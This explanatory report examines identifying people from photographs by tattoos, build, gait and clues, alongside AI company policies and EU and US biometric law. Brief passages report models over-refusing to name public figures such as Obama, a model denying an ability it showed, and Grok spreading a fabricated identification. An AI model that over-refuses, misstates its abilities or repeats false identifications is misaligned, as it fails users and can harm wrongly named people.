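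This is a substantial answer for some of the men. But Cerna names none of them, so we cannot tell from his list what evidence the government had against Hernández. His assurance that officers did not rely on tattoos alone would also hold if an officer had combined a tattoo with a group photograph. He concedes that many of the men had no criminal record in the United States, and argues that the lack of specific information about each one "actually highlights the risk they pose". This is the weakest part of his defence, because if a criminal record is evidence of membership and the absence of one is a sign of danger, no background check could help an innocent man.

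The courts have mostly dealt with questions other than whether a crown tattoo is good evidence of gang membership. In February 2026, a federal judge, James Boasberg, ordered the government to arrange the return of some of the men so that they could challenge their removal. El Salvador had already released them to Venezuela. The government appealed, and Associated Press' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026) reports that the judges who heard the case in September seemed split over whether US courts still had jurisdiction. In August, another appeal ended without a decision on whether the government could use the Alien Enemies Act in this way, according to ABC News' *Appeals court dismisses case challenging Alien Enemies Act* (2026).

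### The knuckles of Kilmar Abrego Garcia

Kilmar Abrego Garcia, a Salvadoran living in Maryland, was also on a flight to El Salvador on 15 March 2025. The government sent him there by mistake, then defended the deportation by arguing that he belonged to another gang, MS-13. Part of its evidence was four small tattoos on his left hand: a marijuana leaf, a smiley face, a cross and a skull.

Accounts on the social network X suggested that the four tattoos stood for M, S, 1 and 3, and their posts drew hundreds of thousands of views. Days later, President Trump shared a photograph of the hand to which someone had digitally added those characters above the tattoos and an explanation below each one. In an interview with ABC News, Trump then insisted that "MS-13" itself appeared on the hand. PolitiFact and Fox News both found that the characters are missing from other recent photographs.

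In this case, it is unusually easy to see how the doubt disappeared. The reading began as a guess about four pictures, then became labels on a photograph, and finally the president described the labels as if they were tattoos. An assistant could make the same mistake if a user uploaded the labeled photograph without explanation, because it might read the letters correctly but not notice that they were added to the image.

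In CBS News' *Experts cast doubt on Trump's claim*, Maya Barak, who studies criminal justice at the University of Michigan-Dearborn, said that MS-13 members have used tattoos of devil horns, the letters M and S, and the numbers 1 and 3. But she and other researchers doubted that a leaf meant M or a skull meant 3. A community activist who had worked with gang members for more than 25 years had never seen such a series of symbols linked to MS-13. Even a genuine gang tattoo may be out of date, as EFF had warned years earlier.

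The White House stood by its reading of the tattoos. A spokesman told Fox News that any immigration officer with field experience would recognise them as MS-13, and that ICE, local police and the Salvadoran government had all reached the same conclusion about the man. Tom Homan, the administration's "border czar", was more careful. He said that tattoos were one factor among many and that "no one's removed just because of a tattoo". That rule is defensible, but it requires each of the other factors to be independent of the tattoo.

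Abrego Garcia later returned to the United States, where he faced criminal charges. A judge dismissed them in May 2026 as a vindictive prosecution, according to Techdirt's *Judge Dismisses Charges Against Kilmar Abrego Garcia* (2026). The government still wanted to deport him, this time to Liberia, but Associated Press' *A hearing on Kilmar Ábrego Garcia’s deportation case is abruptly canceled* (2026) reports that a 6 October hearing on the plan did not go ahead.

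### Crowds and chatbots

People can publicly accuse someone because of a resemblance, even when officials have not named that person. Sunil Tripathi, a student at Brown University, had been missing for a month when two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013. The FBI published pictures of two suspects, and users of the discussion site Reddit thought one of them looked like Tripathi. A false report that police had named him on their radio then spread on Twitter overnight. By morning the police had identified the real bombers, two brothers with no connection to him. Strangers had meanwhile sent abusive messages to his family, who had published his photograph to help find him. A few days later, someone from the university's rowing team spotted his body in the water in Providence.

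An assistant can now supply the wrong name itself. After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, about a bystander, Ahmed al Ahmed, who had disarmed one of the gunmen. Grok told some users that a picture of him showed an Israeli hostage. It also credited his actions to another man, whose name came from a fabricated news story. This mistake denied al Ahmed credit, but an assistant that relies on such stories could just as easily accuse an innocent person of the shooting.

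Software can also invent the evidence. In January 2026, a masked immigration agent shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, and people online used AI to "remove" his mask. No program can recover what a camera did not record, so the software made up the lower half of his face. Users still attached a name to the picture, that of a man who had nothing to do with the shooting. When a model guesses a name because its training rewards an answer, its output may at least include a warning that the guess is uncertain. A realistic portrait includes no such warning, and anyone who compares it with real photographs is likely to find someone who resembles it.

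### When the name is right

Better matching would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also make it easier to find the right person for stalkers, people seeking revenge on witnesses, and abusive men looking for partners who have left them. Hedging does not protect the person in the picture, because a stalker can still follow up on a name that the assistant calls "possible, but far from certain".

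In 2019, a man in Tokyo attacked a pop singer after working out where she lived from pictures she had posted. He told police that he had enlarged her selfies, seen a railway station reflected in her eyes, and identified it using street-level images online. He waited for her there and followed her home. He already knew who she was and used the photographs to find her location. He did this without an AI assistant, but current models can zoom in on a picture and estimate where someone took it.

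Governments can also retaliate against people they correctly identify. J.G.G. told the court that Venezuelan police had detained and tortured him because of his political opinions and his link to a relative who is a known dissident. If someone in his position were photographed at a protest, a caption that correctly named him could be more dangerous to him than a wrong one.

The same search can also be harmless. The BBC used reverse image search to get Belton's name from a picture of his tattooed forearm, and he confirmed with other photographs that the arm was his. He hoped US officials would now realise he was not a Venezuelan gangster. Someone with a grudge against the tattoo's owner could have found him the same way.

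### How often it happens

Nobody knows how often either kind of harm occurs. The best count of wrongful arrests, ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests*, covers only face recognition. It lists known US cases in which police relied on the technology, including two from July and August 2025. The true number could be much higher, because a case reaches the list only if somebody learns that software was involved. Williams's lawyers found this out only because the police had recorded two conflicting results on the same day.

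There is no similar list for tattoos, build or clothing. The government has not released a complete set of the Venezuelans' forms, which would show how many men were given points for tattoos and how many would have scored below eight without them. Even with those forms, someone would have to establish independently which men belonged to the gang.

The share of names an assistant gets wrong matters more than the number, and outsiders can't see either figure. A wrong name that spreads after a shooting becomes news. But if a user privately asks about a neighbour's tattoo, gets the wrong name and stops speaking to the neighbour, no one is likely to report it. Correct names are even harder to count, because people may never learn that a stranger traced them from a photograph.

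## What AI companies allow their assistants to do

A company that doesn't want its assistant to expose people in photographs can forbid it to recognise faces, or forbid it to name anyone in a picture, whatever the clue. If a man is looking into the camera, the assistant will usually refuse to name him under either rule. If he has his back to the camera, only the second rule stops the assistant from naming him based on his tattoo, his build or the logo on his work jacket.

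OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough of their rules for readers to see which kind they chose, though the rules are spread over several documents. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with a product, and the company can suspend those who break it. OpenAI also publishes a specification of how its models should behave and trains them to follow it. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation in its own apps.

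### What blind users asked for

In March 2023, OpenAI and Be My Eyes, an organisation that builds tools for blind people, began work on an app called Be My AI. It used GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could read images, to describe photographs that blind users took with their phones. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) reports that nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tested the app until early August. By September, 16,000 testers were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day.

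The testers repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. OpenAI accepted that a sighted person learns this "simply by standing in any public space or looking in a mirror". One tester wrote that getting descriptions of family members, living and dead, had been "incredible".

At first the app often withheld these descriptions. In a blog post, *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (18 September 2023), Be My Eyes told users that OpenAI's system might blur faces or leave them out of a description, and that the app might refuse some pictures. These limits made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photographs. Be My Eyes stressed that it was asking only for "basic facial and human descriptions", and left identification out of its request because of the legal complications.

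A week later, OpenAI said that, as a compromise, it was designing safeguards to let the app describe faces and people without naming anyone. The restriction would then apply to names instead of faces. Blurring hides the man's face but leaves his tattoo and name badge visible, so a model could still identify him. A ban on naming would let a blind user hear what the man's face looks like, but the app would not use any clue to name him.

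OpenAI added that it hoped one day to let blind people identify others "just like sighted people do". Taken literally, that is a fairly modest goal. A sighted woman recognises her sister, her colleagues and some celebrities, but she wouldn't know who the man in the work jacket was if he walked past. Equal access is therefore a strong argument for telling a blind user that her sister has come in, and a good one for telling her which politician is on the news, but it gives little support to naming strangers.

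Recognising a sister is also the easier task. The user could supply pictures of a dozen people she knows, and the app would compare each new face only with those. At the false match rate of 1 in 10,000 assumed earlier for tattoos, it would mistake about one passer-by in 800 for one of the twelve.

Even rare mistakes matter more to someone who can't check them. Testers complained that the Be My Eyes app made basic errors with great confidence, and one said it had described a dish that was not on the menu. Be My Eyes warned users not to rely on it for reading prescriptions or crossing the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer to check an answer. A blind user who hears the wrong name for someone also can't look at the person and notice that it doesn't fit.

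### OpenAI's reasons for restricting faces

OpenAI's stated reasons were that analysing faces raises privacy concerns, is subject to particular laws and may produce biased results. The privacy concern applies equally to tattoos, since a stranger who traces a man through a tattoo on his forearm has exposed him just as much. The concern about bias applies at least partly, because NIST found that some tattoo software had difficulty with very dark skin. Only the legal reason may apply differently to faces and tattoos, depending on what a law counts as biometric. That probably explains why so many company rules mention faces and biometrics but not tattoos.

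In 2023, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V would identify celebrities, members of Congress and OpenAI's own employees, and trained it to refuse whether or not the person was famous.

OpenAI also made the model refuse what it called ungrounded inferences, which are conclusions about a person that neither the picture nor the user's text can justify. One of its examples was the question "what job does she have?" The restriction doesn't depend on the person's face, so it would also stop a model from concluding that the man served in a navy because he has an anchor tattoo. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped that later models could answer such questions when little was at stake.

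OpenAI was less worried about location. It recognised that a model could help to find people who did not want to be found, but was somewhat reassured that GPT-4V could usually name only the city. That reassurance no longer holds, because o3 located photographs taken at private homes with a median error of about a kilometre.

### OpenAI's usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, prohibit customers from building facial recognition databases without the consent of the people in them, or carrying out "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces". More generally, customers may not compromise other people's privacy, for example by profiling them or distributing their private or sensitive information without authorisation.

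The policies don't address naming a person in a single photograph, whether from the face or other traits. A user who uploads the picture of the man and asks who he is has not built a database, and identifying someone from an old photograph is not real-time identification. The general privacy rule might still apply, but only if the man's name counts as private or sensitive information. His colleagues and neighbours all know his name, but they may not know that he was on that street.

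OpenAI is stricter about inferring attributes. It bars customers from classifying people by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", and lists inferring sensitive attributes as an example. A tattoo is presumably a personal trait, so a user who sorted photographs by religious symbol, as EFF feared the police would do, would seem to break the rules even without naming anyone.

Customers also may not predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". The word "solely" weakens this rule, because an officer could cite one police report along with a tattoo and argue that it no longer applies.

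OpenAI requires police and intelligence agencies to get its approval before using its products for their work, and it bars all users from automating high-stakes decisions about migration without human review. Human review offers limited protection when the reviewer shares the officer's mistake. With the US attorney general's points form, for example, a supervisor who also believed that crowns were a gang sign would have had no reason to object. OpenAI can also grant partners exceptions to some of its rules, so an approved agency may be able to do things that ordinary customers are not allowed to do.

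### Privacy in the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to respond. In the October 2025 edition, the privacy rule has the highest level of authority, so neither users nor third-party app developers can switch it off. The model must decline requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. For public figures, the model should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure".

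OpenAI illustrates this with a user who asks for the phone number of Toronto's mayor. The model should give the office number but decline to give the personal one. Refusing to give the office number also counts as a violation, so OpenAI treats declining a harmless request as a mistake.

The test in OpenAI's privacy rule can be applied to photographs, although none of the rule's examples involves one. If a picture shows the mayor opening a library, naming her should be acceptable, because her name is public and the event is part of her job. If it shows her leaving a cancer clinic, her name is still public, but attaching it to the picture may reveal something about her health. The result is the same whether the model recognised her by her face or by her chain of office, so the rule is more about naming people than about faces, although OpenAI doesn't describe it that way.

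The *Model Spec* also allows the model to turn an alumni directory uploaded by a user into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers, because the user already has the information. The model must not add restricted information of its own. By the same reasoning, it could read out the name on a man's badge, which the user supplied with the photograph, but could not work out his name from a tattoo if that name counts as private. This extends OpenAI's reasoning, and OpenAI might not accept it for photographs of strangers.

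The model also can't rely much on the user's purpose. In its rule on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells the model to assume good intentions when a request is unclear, and never to ask users to explain themselves in order to decide whether to refuse. That makes some sense, since a stalker can claim that the woman in the picture is his cousin. But unless the user volunteers a reason, the model has to judge the risk from the picture and the request alone.

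OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. GPT-5's refusals to answer questions about public figures, even when the answers were widely published, may be an example.

### Anthropic's usage policy

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company policies. Customers may not collect or solicit private information without permission, and Anthropic includes biometric data and facial recognition in that category. They also may not track people without consent by monitoring their location, biometrics, movements or associations.

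Anthropic's ban on tracking goes further than OpenAI's ban on real-time identification, because it covers "analysis of previously collected data". A customer who followed the man from clip to clip by his brown jacket would be monitoring his movements, whether or not a jacket counts as biometric. The ban also covers monitoring in law enforcement investigations, so a company could not ordinarily build a product like Veritone's Track on Claude, but Anthropic may agree to different terms with some government customers.

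The clause that comes closest to banning the naming of strangers forbids customers to "identify, unmask, or locate people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm them. It covers any method of identification, whether by tattoo or by face. But it applies only to those purposes, so a customer who is merely curious about a stranger doesn't break it, and Claude cannot distinguish that customer from a stalker who gives no reason. It is also unclear whether walking down a street counts as "anonymous activity", a phrase that better fits an unsigned social media account.

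Anthropic's rule on inferring people's attributes is narrower than OpenAI's. It prohibits systems that use biometric data to sort people by race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexuality or sex life. Gang membership is not on the list, and a tattoo might not count as biometric data. A separate rule covers much of that gap by barring customers from using Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest or detain anyone. An officer who asked Claude whether a crown tattoo justified an arrest would break that rule even if Claude didn't name anyone.

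Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules as long as it doesn't serve a prohibited purpose. A reporter could presumably use Claude to do what the BBC did when it traced Pete Belton from a picture of his forearm.

### "Completely face blind"

The most explicit rule on naming people appeared in the system prompt for Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 12 July 2024, which Anthropic published on its *System Prompts* page. Claude had to respond "as if it is completely face blind". If an image contained a human face, Claude could not name anyone in it or mention details that it could know only by recognising the person. It could ask the user who the person was. If the user gave a name, Claude could discuss that person but never confirm that they were the one in the picture.

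A stricter version of the rule, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, also covered "famous celebrities, business people, or politicians" and ruled out hints, such as mentioning the person's occupation.

This instruction applied only when an image contained a face, but it then prohibited Claude from naming people by any means. If the man in the work jacket turned towards the camera, Claude could not name him even from a badge that read "Daniel". If he turned away, Claude was instructed to "respond normally", and nothing else in the July 2024 prompt stopped it from using the badge, the tattoo or the logo to name him. Read literally, the instruction would still prohibit naming anyone in the picture, including him, if a stranger's face was visible in the background.

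The comparison with face blindness made the instruction harder to interpret. People who cannot recognise faces often know their friends by voice, hair, walk or clothes, and they can read a name badge. Claude was supposed to answer as such a person would, but also never to name anybody. A model that gave more weight to the comparison might name a man from his tattoo because it interpreted the instruction as allowing this.

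Anthropic also made Claude less honest by telling it to answer as if it could not recognise famous people, when it could recognise some. The Haiku prompt added that when Claude "cannot or will not help", it should not explain why. A user who gets no name then can't tell whether the picture was too poor or a rule prevented an answer. This matters to a blind user, who could take a better photograph in the first case but would need to ask someone else in the second.

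Mistral's model has the same problem as Claude. In the July 2025 comparison of six models, it responded that it couldn't identify people in images, even though it had correctly named Barack Obama, according to minimaxir (2025), the developer who ran the comparison.

The instruction applied only in Anthropic's own apps. Willison (2024) noted in *Anthropic Release Notes* that developers who connect to Claude directly do not get these prompts, and wondered whether Claude might be better with faces there than he had thought. In the 2025 comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 also declined at first to name Obama over a direct connection, which partly answers his question.

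### After the face-blind prompt

A year after Anthropic published the instruction, it seems to have disappeared from the main prompt. In July 2025, minimaxir found nothing specifically about privacy in the prompt for Claude's web app, although the app still would not name Obama. In Anthropic's April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, the rules on refusals deal with child safety, weapons, malicious code and fiction about real public figures, but do not mention faces or identifying people.

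The refusals therefore probably come from training. The developer attributes them to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later behaviour. Training would also explain why Claude refused over a direct connection, which does not include Anthropic's prompt. But it may not be the whole explanation, because the 2026 prompt lists a reminder about images among the messages that Anthropic may add to a conversation, for example when software flags what a user has written. The prompt does not give the reminder's wording.

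A rule is harder to examine when a model learns it in training than when it is written in a prompt. Anyone who read the 2024 prompt could see that it did not apply to a picture without a face, and could object. If a model has learned to refuse from thousands of rated answers, there may be no text that shows whether the rule covers tattoos or name badges, so outsiders have to find its limits by trying different pictures.

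### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules of OpenAI and Anthropic. Other companies, including Google, Meta, xAI and Amazon, set their own. "Silent" means the rule does not address the point, though the assistant may still refuse because of its training.

| | OpenAI's usage policies (2026) | Privacy rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) | Privacy and surveillance rules in Anthropic's usage policy (2026) | Anthropic's face-blind prompt (2024) |
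|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | No face databases without consent; silent on naming someone in one photograph | Silent | No facial recognition to track people without consent | No naming |
| Tattoo or build | Silent on naming; no classifying people by personal traits | Silent | Silent on tattoos and build; no unmasking people in order to harm them | No naming if the picture contains a face; otherwise no restriction |
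| Contextual clue | Silent | Silent | Silent on such clues; no unmasking people in order to harm them | No naming if the picture contains a face; otherwise no restriction |
| Public figure | Silent | May give public information that is unlikely to cause harm | Silent | No exception |
| Name supplied by the user | Silent | Silent | Silent | May discuss the named person but not confirm the match |

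Only the face-blind prompt dealt directly with naming someone in a photograph, and it no longer appears to be in use. The two usage policies mainly restrict what customers may build and the purposes for which they may seek information. That is a reasonable way to stop a surveillance company, which has to build a product and may need a contract. It is much less effective against a single user with one photograph, because the AI company sees only the picture and a short question.

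### Refusing to name a president

The most common complaint about these rules is that they protect people who don't need it. When ChatGPT and Claude would not name Obama in a photograph from his 2008 campaign, minimaxir said that public figures arguably fall outside the companies' rules on compromising privacy. Obama was speaking at a public event, and anyone can find his name in seconds with an image search. The refusal inconveniences people who sort photograph archives and keeps a blind user from learning what nearly every sighted person would see at once.

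Google's Gemini, by contrast, readily named public figures in July 2025, and minimaxir roughly estimated that it was right more than 90% of the time. Google's written policy may differ from how the model behaved.

The complaint is convincing for a president at a campaign event, but less so as a reason to let assistants name anyone they recognise. If a model is right 90% of the time, a user who asks it about 1,000 pictures of celebrities would get up to 100 wrong names, some of which could belong to people who were never there. Pictures of ordinary people who resemble celebrities, or have copied their tattoos, would add errors. An exception for public figures also has to account for what the picture shows, since even a president may have good reason not to be named in a hospital waiting room.

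Another difficulty, which minimaxir also raises, is deciding how notable someone must be before a model may name them. He doubts that naming public figures is among the ten worst harms of language models, but he expects that models could start to identify private people if they improve while companies relax their rules.

Letting the model name anyone it recognises from training would spare a company from defining fame, but the number of captioned pictures a model has seen of someone is a poor measure of their public role. A teenager whose embarrassing video spread around the world may appear in more of those pictures than a cabinet minister. With web search, the model could also name people it did not recognise from training.

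## Which traits the law counts as biometric

OpenAI gave legal concerns as one reason for restricting identification from faces, and lawmakers treat faces differently from most other traits. Laws in Illinois and Texas list a few bodily measurements, including face geometry but not tattoos, build, gait or clothing. The European Union instead uses a general definition that covers gait and may cover some tattoos.

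The table shows whether each trait counts as biometric under the four main definitions, assuming software has measured it and turned it into numbers.

| Trait | EU: GDPR | EU: AI Act | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tattoo | Unsettled | Yes, according to the European Commission | No | No |
| Height and build | Seldom distinctive enough | Probably | No | No |
| Gait | Yes, if it can single someone out | Yes | No | No |
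| Clothing | No | No | No | No |

### The GDPR's four conditions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all personal data, which means information about anyone who is identified or could be. If anyone could work out who the man in the work jacket is, the photograph, his tattoo and his jacket are all personal data. "Processing" is just as broad, as the AI Now Institute (2023) notes, and includes collecting, storing, consulting and disclosing data. An organisation needs a legal basis for any processing, such as consent or a legitimate interest that the man's rights do not override.

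Biometric data is a smaller category with stricter rules. PANELFIT's *Biometric data*, a guide to the GDPR, splits the definition into four conditions. The information must be personal data, result from "specific technical processing", relate to someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and "allow or confirm" that person's unique identification.

An ordinary photograph does not meet the second condition. Ireland's government used this point in a parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2018) to explain why collecting a JPEG and printing it on a public services card did not involve biometric data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the UK's version of the GDPR, explains that a photograph can become biometric data only after further technical steps, such as extracting someone's features and converting them into a template, a set of numbers used for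 comparison.

Gait is the easiest of the four traits to classify. The ICO lists gait analysis as a behavioural biometric technique, so a template of the man's walk would count as biometric if it could single him out. A jacket doesn't count because it isn't a characteristic of his body.

Height and build are physical characteristics, but they usually fail the last condition. In the imaginary city, 100,000 adults have the man's build. A detailed embedding of his body shape would narrow the search further, but FarSight's body-shape model missed most of the people it should have found. The GDPR sets no accuracy threshold for when data "allows" unique identification, and no court seems to have set one.

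Tattoos are harder to classify. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) interprets physical characteristics as biological ones, such as ear shape, and ink isn't biological. Tattoos also vary in how distinctive they are. A custom portrait may be unique, while 200 people in a city might have the same anchor. A jacket logo could narrow those 200 to one, but the legal definition concerns whether the biometric data itself allows identification. A combination of weak clues is therefore probably still ordinary personal data, even when it identifies one person.

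It is also unclear whether an assistant does any "specific technical processing". It converts every uploaded picture into numbers, whatever the picture shows. This is arguably general image processing that creates no template of anyone. But the numbers encode the man's body, and the assistant may use them to work out who he is. No court appears to have decided this question, which matters as much for faces as for tattoos.

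### What Article 9 adds

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits organisations from processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. The ICO stresses that whether this rule applies depends on the organisation's purpose. A search to identify someone counts even if it finds no match, and Article 9 applies from the moment the organisation collects the data for it. If an assistant's analysis of a video of the man walking did produce biometric data, the biometric rule would probably cover the question "Who is this?" but would not cover "Does he have a limp?"

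That second question might still fall under Article 9, because the article also protects information about health, religion, politics, union membership and sexuality. According to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the EU's Court of Justice has held that this protection applies whenever processing can reveal such information. A tattooed crucifix or a union badge on a jacket may therefore qualify because of its meaning, even if neither is biometric.

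### Identification and sorting under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's law on AI systems, defines biometric data without the GDPR's condition about unique identification. The Future of Privacy Forum considers this definition broader than the GDPR's. But under *Recital 14*, the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR, so it is not certain how much the omission changes. Czarnocki, Jasserand and Kindt observe in *AI Acts' Ripple Effect on Biometric Data* that the GDPR's definition also seems narrower than those in technical standards and may exclude images such as photographs.

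The AI Act defines biometric identification as automatically recognising human features to establish who someone is, by comparing those features with biometric data in a database. Recital 15 lists body shape, gait, posture, face, voice and odour as examples. It doesn't mention tattoos or clothing, but the list is not exhaustive.

A separate rule prohibits biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by their biometric data, when it is used to infer their race, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give software that claims to deduce people's religion from their tattoos as an example of a prohibited system. They exclude clothes and accessories, "such as scarfs or crosses", from biometric categorisation. Software that infers a man's faith from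 a cross on his chest would therefore break the rule if the cross is a tattoo but not if it hangs on a chain, although the inference and the possible harm are the same.

This ban addresses much of EFF's objection to sorting people by symbol, at least in Europe. It would not have helped the Venezuelans, even if it had applied to them, because it does not cover gang membership. It also exempts the labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. The European Commission's example is police using tattoos on abusers' hands to find suspects in child abuse images.

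It is uncertain whether a general assistant counts as a categorisation system. The definition covers systems whose purpose is to sort people, and nobody builds an assistant mainly for that. A company that instructed one to sort a thousand photographs by religious tattoo would have a weak defence, but the case of a user asking about one crucifix tattoo is less clear. The Commission's guidelines cannot settle the matter, because they are not binding and authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

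### The bans that name faces or police

The Act also prohibits using AI to build or expand facial recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV. The European Commission confirms that this ban does not apply to other biometric data, so a company that scraped millions of pictures of tattoos or videos of people walking would not break it. The company would still need a legal basis under the GDPR. The Commission has concluded that there is no such basis for indiscriminate scraping to build face databases, and a tattoo database would face many of the same objections. OpenAI also lists the ban for faces only in *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, which is addressed to its customers.

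The Commission treats a search that takes one person's picture and looks for matching faces as targeted rather than indiscriminate scraping, and doubts that the matches would form a "database". That doubt also matters for identification, because the Act's definition of it requires a database for comparison.

The ban on real-time biometric identification in public places covers body shape and gait as well as faces. It restricts only law enforcement, with exceptions for missing people, serious threats and suspects in serious crimes. Police who search recorded footage must instead follow the rules for high-risk systems.

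Those high-risk rules will apply to biometric systems from 2 December 2027, under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July. Most systems already on the market by then will be covered only if their design changes significantly, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030. The prohibitions described above have applied since February 2025. Two more apply from 2 December 2026, but they concern fake intimate images and child abuse material.

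The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in the same package. According to Biometric Update's *EU publishes Digital Omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*, the changes include clarifying when data stops being "personal". A narrower definition of personal data could affect clips of an unnamed man in a brown jacket, since the GDPR protects him only while somebody could identify him.

### The lists in Illinois and Texas

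Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act defines a biometric identifier as a fingerprint, a voiceprint, a retina or iris scan, or a scan of hand or face geometry (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/10*). A company or private individual must get a person's written release before collecting one, and people can themselves sue over violations.

The legislature also excluded photographs, "tattoo descriptions" and physical descriptions such as height and weight, among other things. An identifier has to be on the first list to count, and tattoos aren't on it, so a lawyer would gain little by arguing that an embedding of a tattoo is not a description because nobody can read it. Gait and clothing are not on the first list either, though the legislature did not explicitly exclude them.

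Although the law excludes photographs, federal judges have allowed lawsuits over face templates that companies extracted from them, because scans of face geometry are on the law's list of biometric traits. The list has no entry that covers a template made the same way from a photograph of a forearm. "Hand geometry" is listed, but it refers to the shape of the hand, so it presumably wouldn't cover a knuckle tattoo.

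Texas has almost the same list but no exclusions, though its law is narrower in other respects. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 503. Biometric Identifiers* requires notice and consent only when someone captures an identifier for a commercial purpose, a term the statute does not define. In *New Texas AI Law Affects Collection and Use of Biometric Identifiers*, the law firm FBT Gibbons advises companies to assume the term means any business purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Texas Capture Or Use Of Biometric Identifier Act*.

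Under amendments that took effect in January 2026, a company doesn't have a person's consent merely because a picture of them is online, unless that person made the picture public. The amendments also let developers process biometric identifiers to train and offer AI models, but this exemption ends if someone uses a system "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a specific individual". An assistant that named people from face geometry could lose the exemption. The law doesn't count tattoos as biometric identifiers, so an assistant wouldn't need the exemption to name people from them.

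Texas also restricts its own agencies. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) defines biometric data to include any unique biological characteristic used to identify someone. This could include gait, but the definition excludes data generated from photographs, video or audio, and therefore most gait recognition. The chapter also bars agencies from using AI to identify a particular person by gathering pictures from the internet without consent, if the gathering would infringe a legal right the person already has. This restriction doesn't depend on the trait, so it could apply to a search for a tattoo.

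### City bans on face recognition

San Francisco banned its city departments from using face recognition in 2019. The ordinance covers software that helps identify or verify people from their faces, so software that follows them by tattoo, build, gait or clothing, such as Veritone's Track, falls outside it.

Oakland later adopted a wider ban, which covers face recognition and other software that recognises people at a distance by their physiological, biological or behavioural characteristics. Gait clearly qualifies, and body shape probably does. Tattoos are as debatable here as under the GDPR, and no court seems to have ruled on whether they are physiological or biological characteristics. Clothing is neither, so Oakland's police might be barred from using a tool that relies on body size but allowed to use one that relies only on boots and backpacks.

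Both bans restrict the city government, not residents using an AI assistant on a phone. A Texas city probably could not pass either ban, because the state's AI law overrides local rules on the use of AI systems.

### Regulating a technique or an outcome

Most of these rules restrict measuring certain traits in certain ways, whether or not anyone learns a name or comes to harm. Others restrict an outcome, such as exposing someone's identity in order to harass them, whatever the method.

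Rules about specific techniques, such as face scanning, are easier to follow and enforce. A company knows whether its software scans faces, and a regulator can act before anyone is harmed. Face recognition also deserves special attention because nearly everyone's face appears online and few people can hide theirs for long. But companies can get around such rules by switching to another trait that gives much the same result. The rules may also restrict harmless uses, such as sorting a family's photographs.

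Rules about outcomes apply equally whether someone is identified by a tattoo, a walk or a name badge. But a court usually has to establish what the person making the identification intended or what harm followed, often after the damage is done. An outcome rule that ignored intent and harm, such as a ban on naming anyone without consent, would avoid that problem but prohibit much ordinary journalism. The BBC would have broken such a ban when it traced Pete Belton from a picture of his arm.

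The GDPR combines the two approaches. Its general rules apply to a name however an organisation found it, but whether its biometric rules also apply depends on the technique used.

### A tattoo, a web search and a name

Suppose a user uploads the photograph of the man in the work jacket and asks who he is. The assistant searches the web for the anchor tattoo, finds a captioned picture on a tattoo artist's page and gives the user the name. The man is a private person and has not agreed to any of this.

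If the user lives in the EU and keeps the name to himself, he has probably broken no data protection rule. The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, and the AI Act has a similar exemption for people who use AI outside their work. He loses the GDPR exemption if he posts the name publicly. The Court of Justice decided this in 2003 in *Lindqvist*, a case about a woman who had put information about fellow church volunteers on a web page. An employer or landlord who ran the same search for business would not have the exemption.

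The AI company can't rely on the household exemption either, so it needs a legal basis for processing the man's data. Which basis it could use depends on whether the tattoo search involved biometric data, and the law on that is unsettled. If it did not, the company could argue that it has a legitimate interest in answering questions. That interest would have to outweigh the man's interest in walking down a street unnamed, and the argument seems weak when the user gave no reason for asking. If the search did involve biometric data, Article 9 would apply and the company would have almost no case, because it would need something like the man's explicit consent, which it doesn't have. It might cite the exception for data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the artist posted the captioned picture, and a stranger took the other one.

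The company must also take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate. If the assistant named one of the other 199 people with the anchor, that person could complain too. None of the AI Act's prohibitions clearly applies, because the assistant did not build a face database, infer a sensitive fact or work for the police.

In Illinois and Texas, neither the user nor the company has broken the biometric laws, because nobody scanned a trait on either state's list. This could change if the man's face were visible and the assistant compared it with the face in the captioned picture. A lawyer would then have to show that the model had made a scan or record of face geometry. Courts have also not settled whether general assistants do this.

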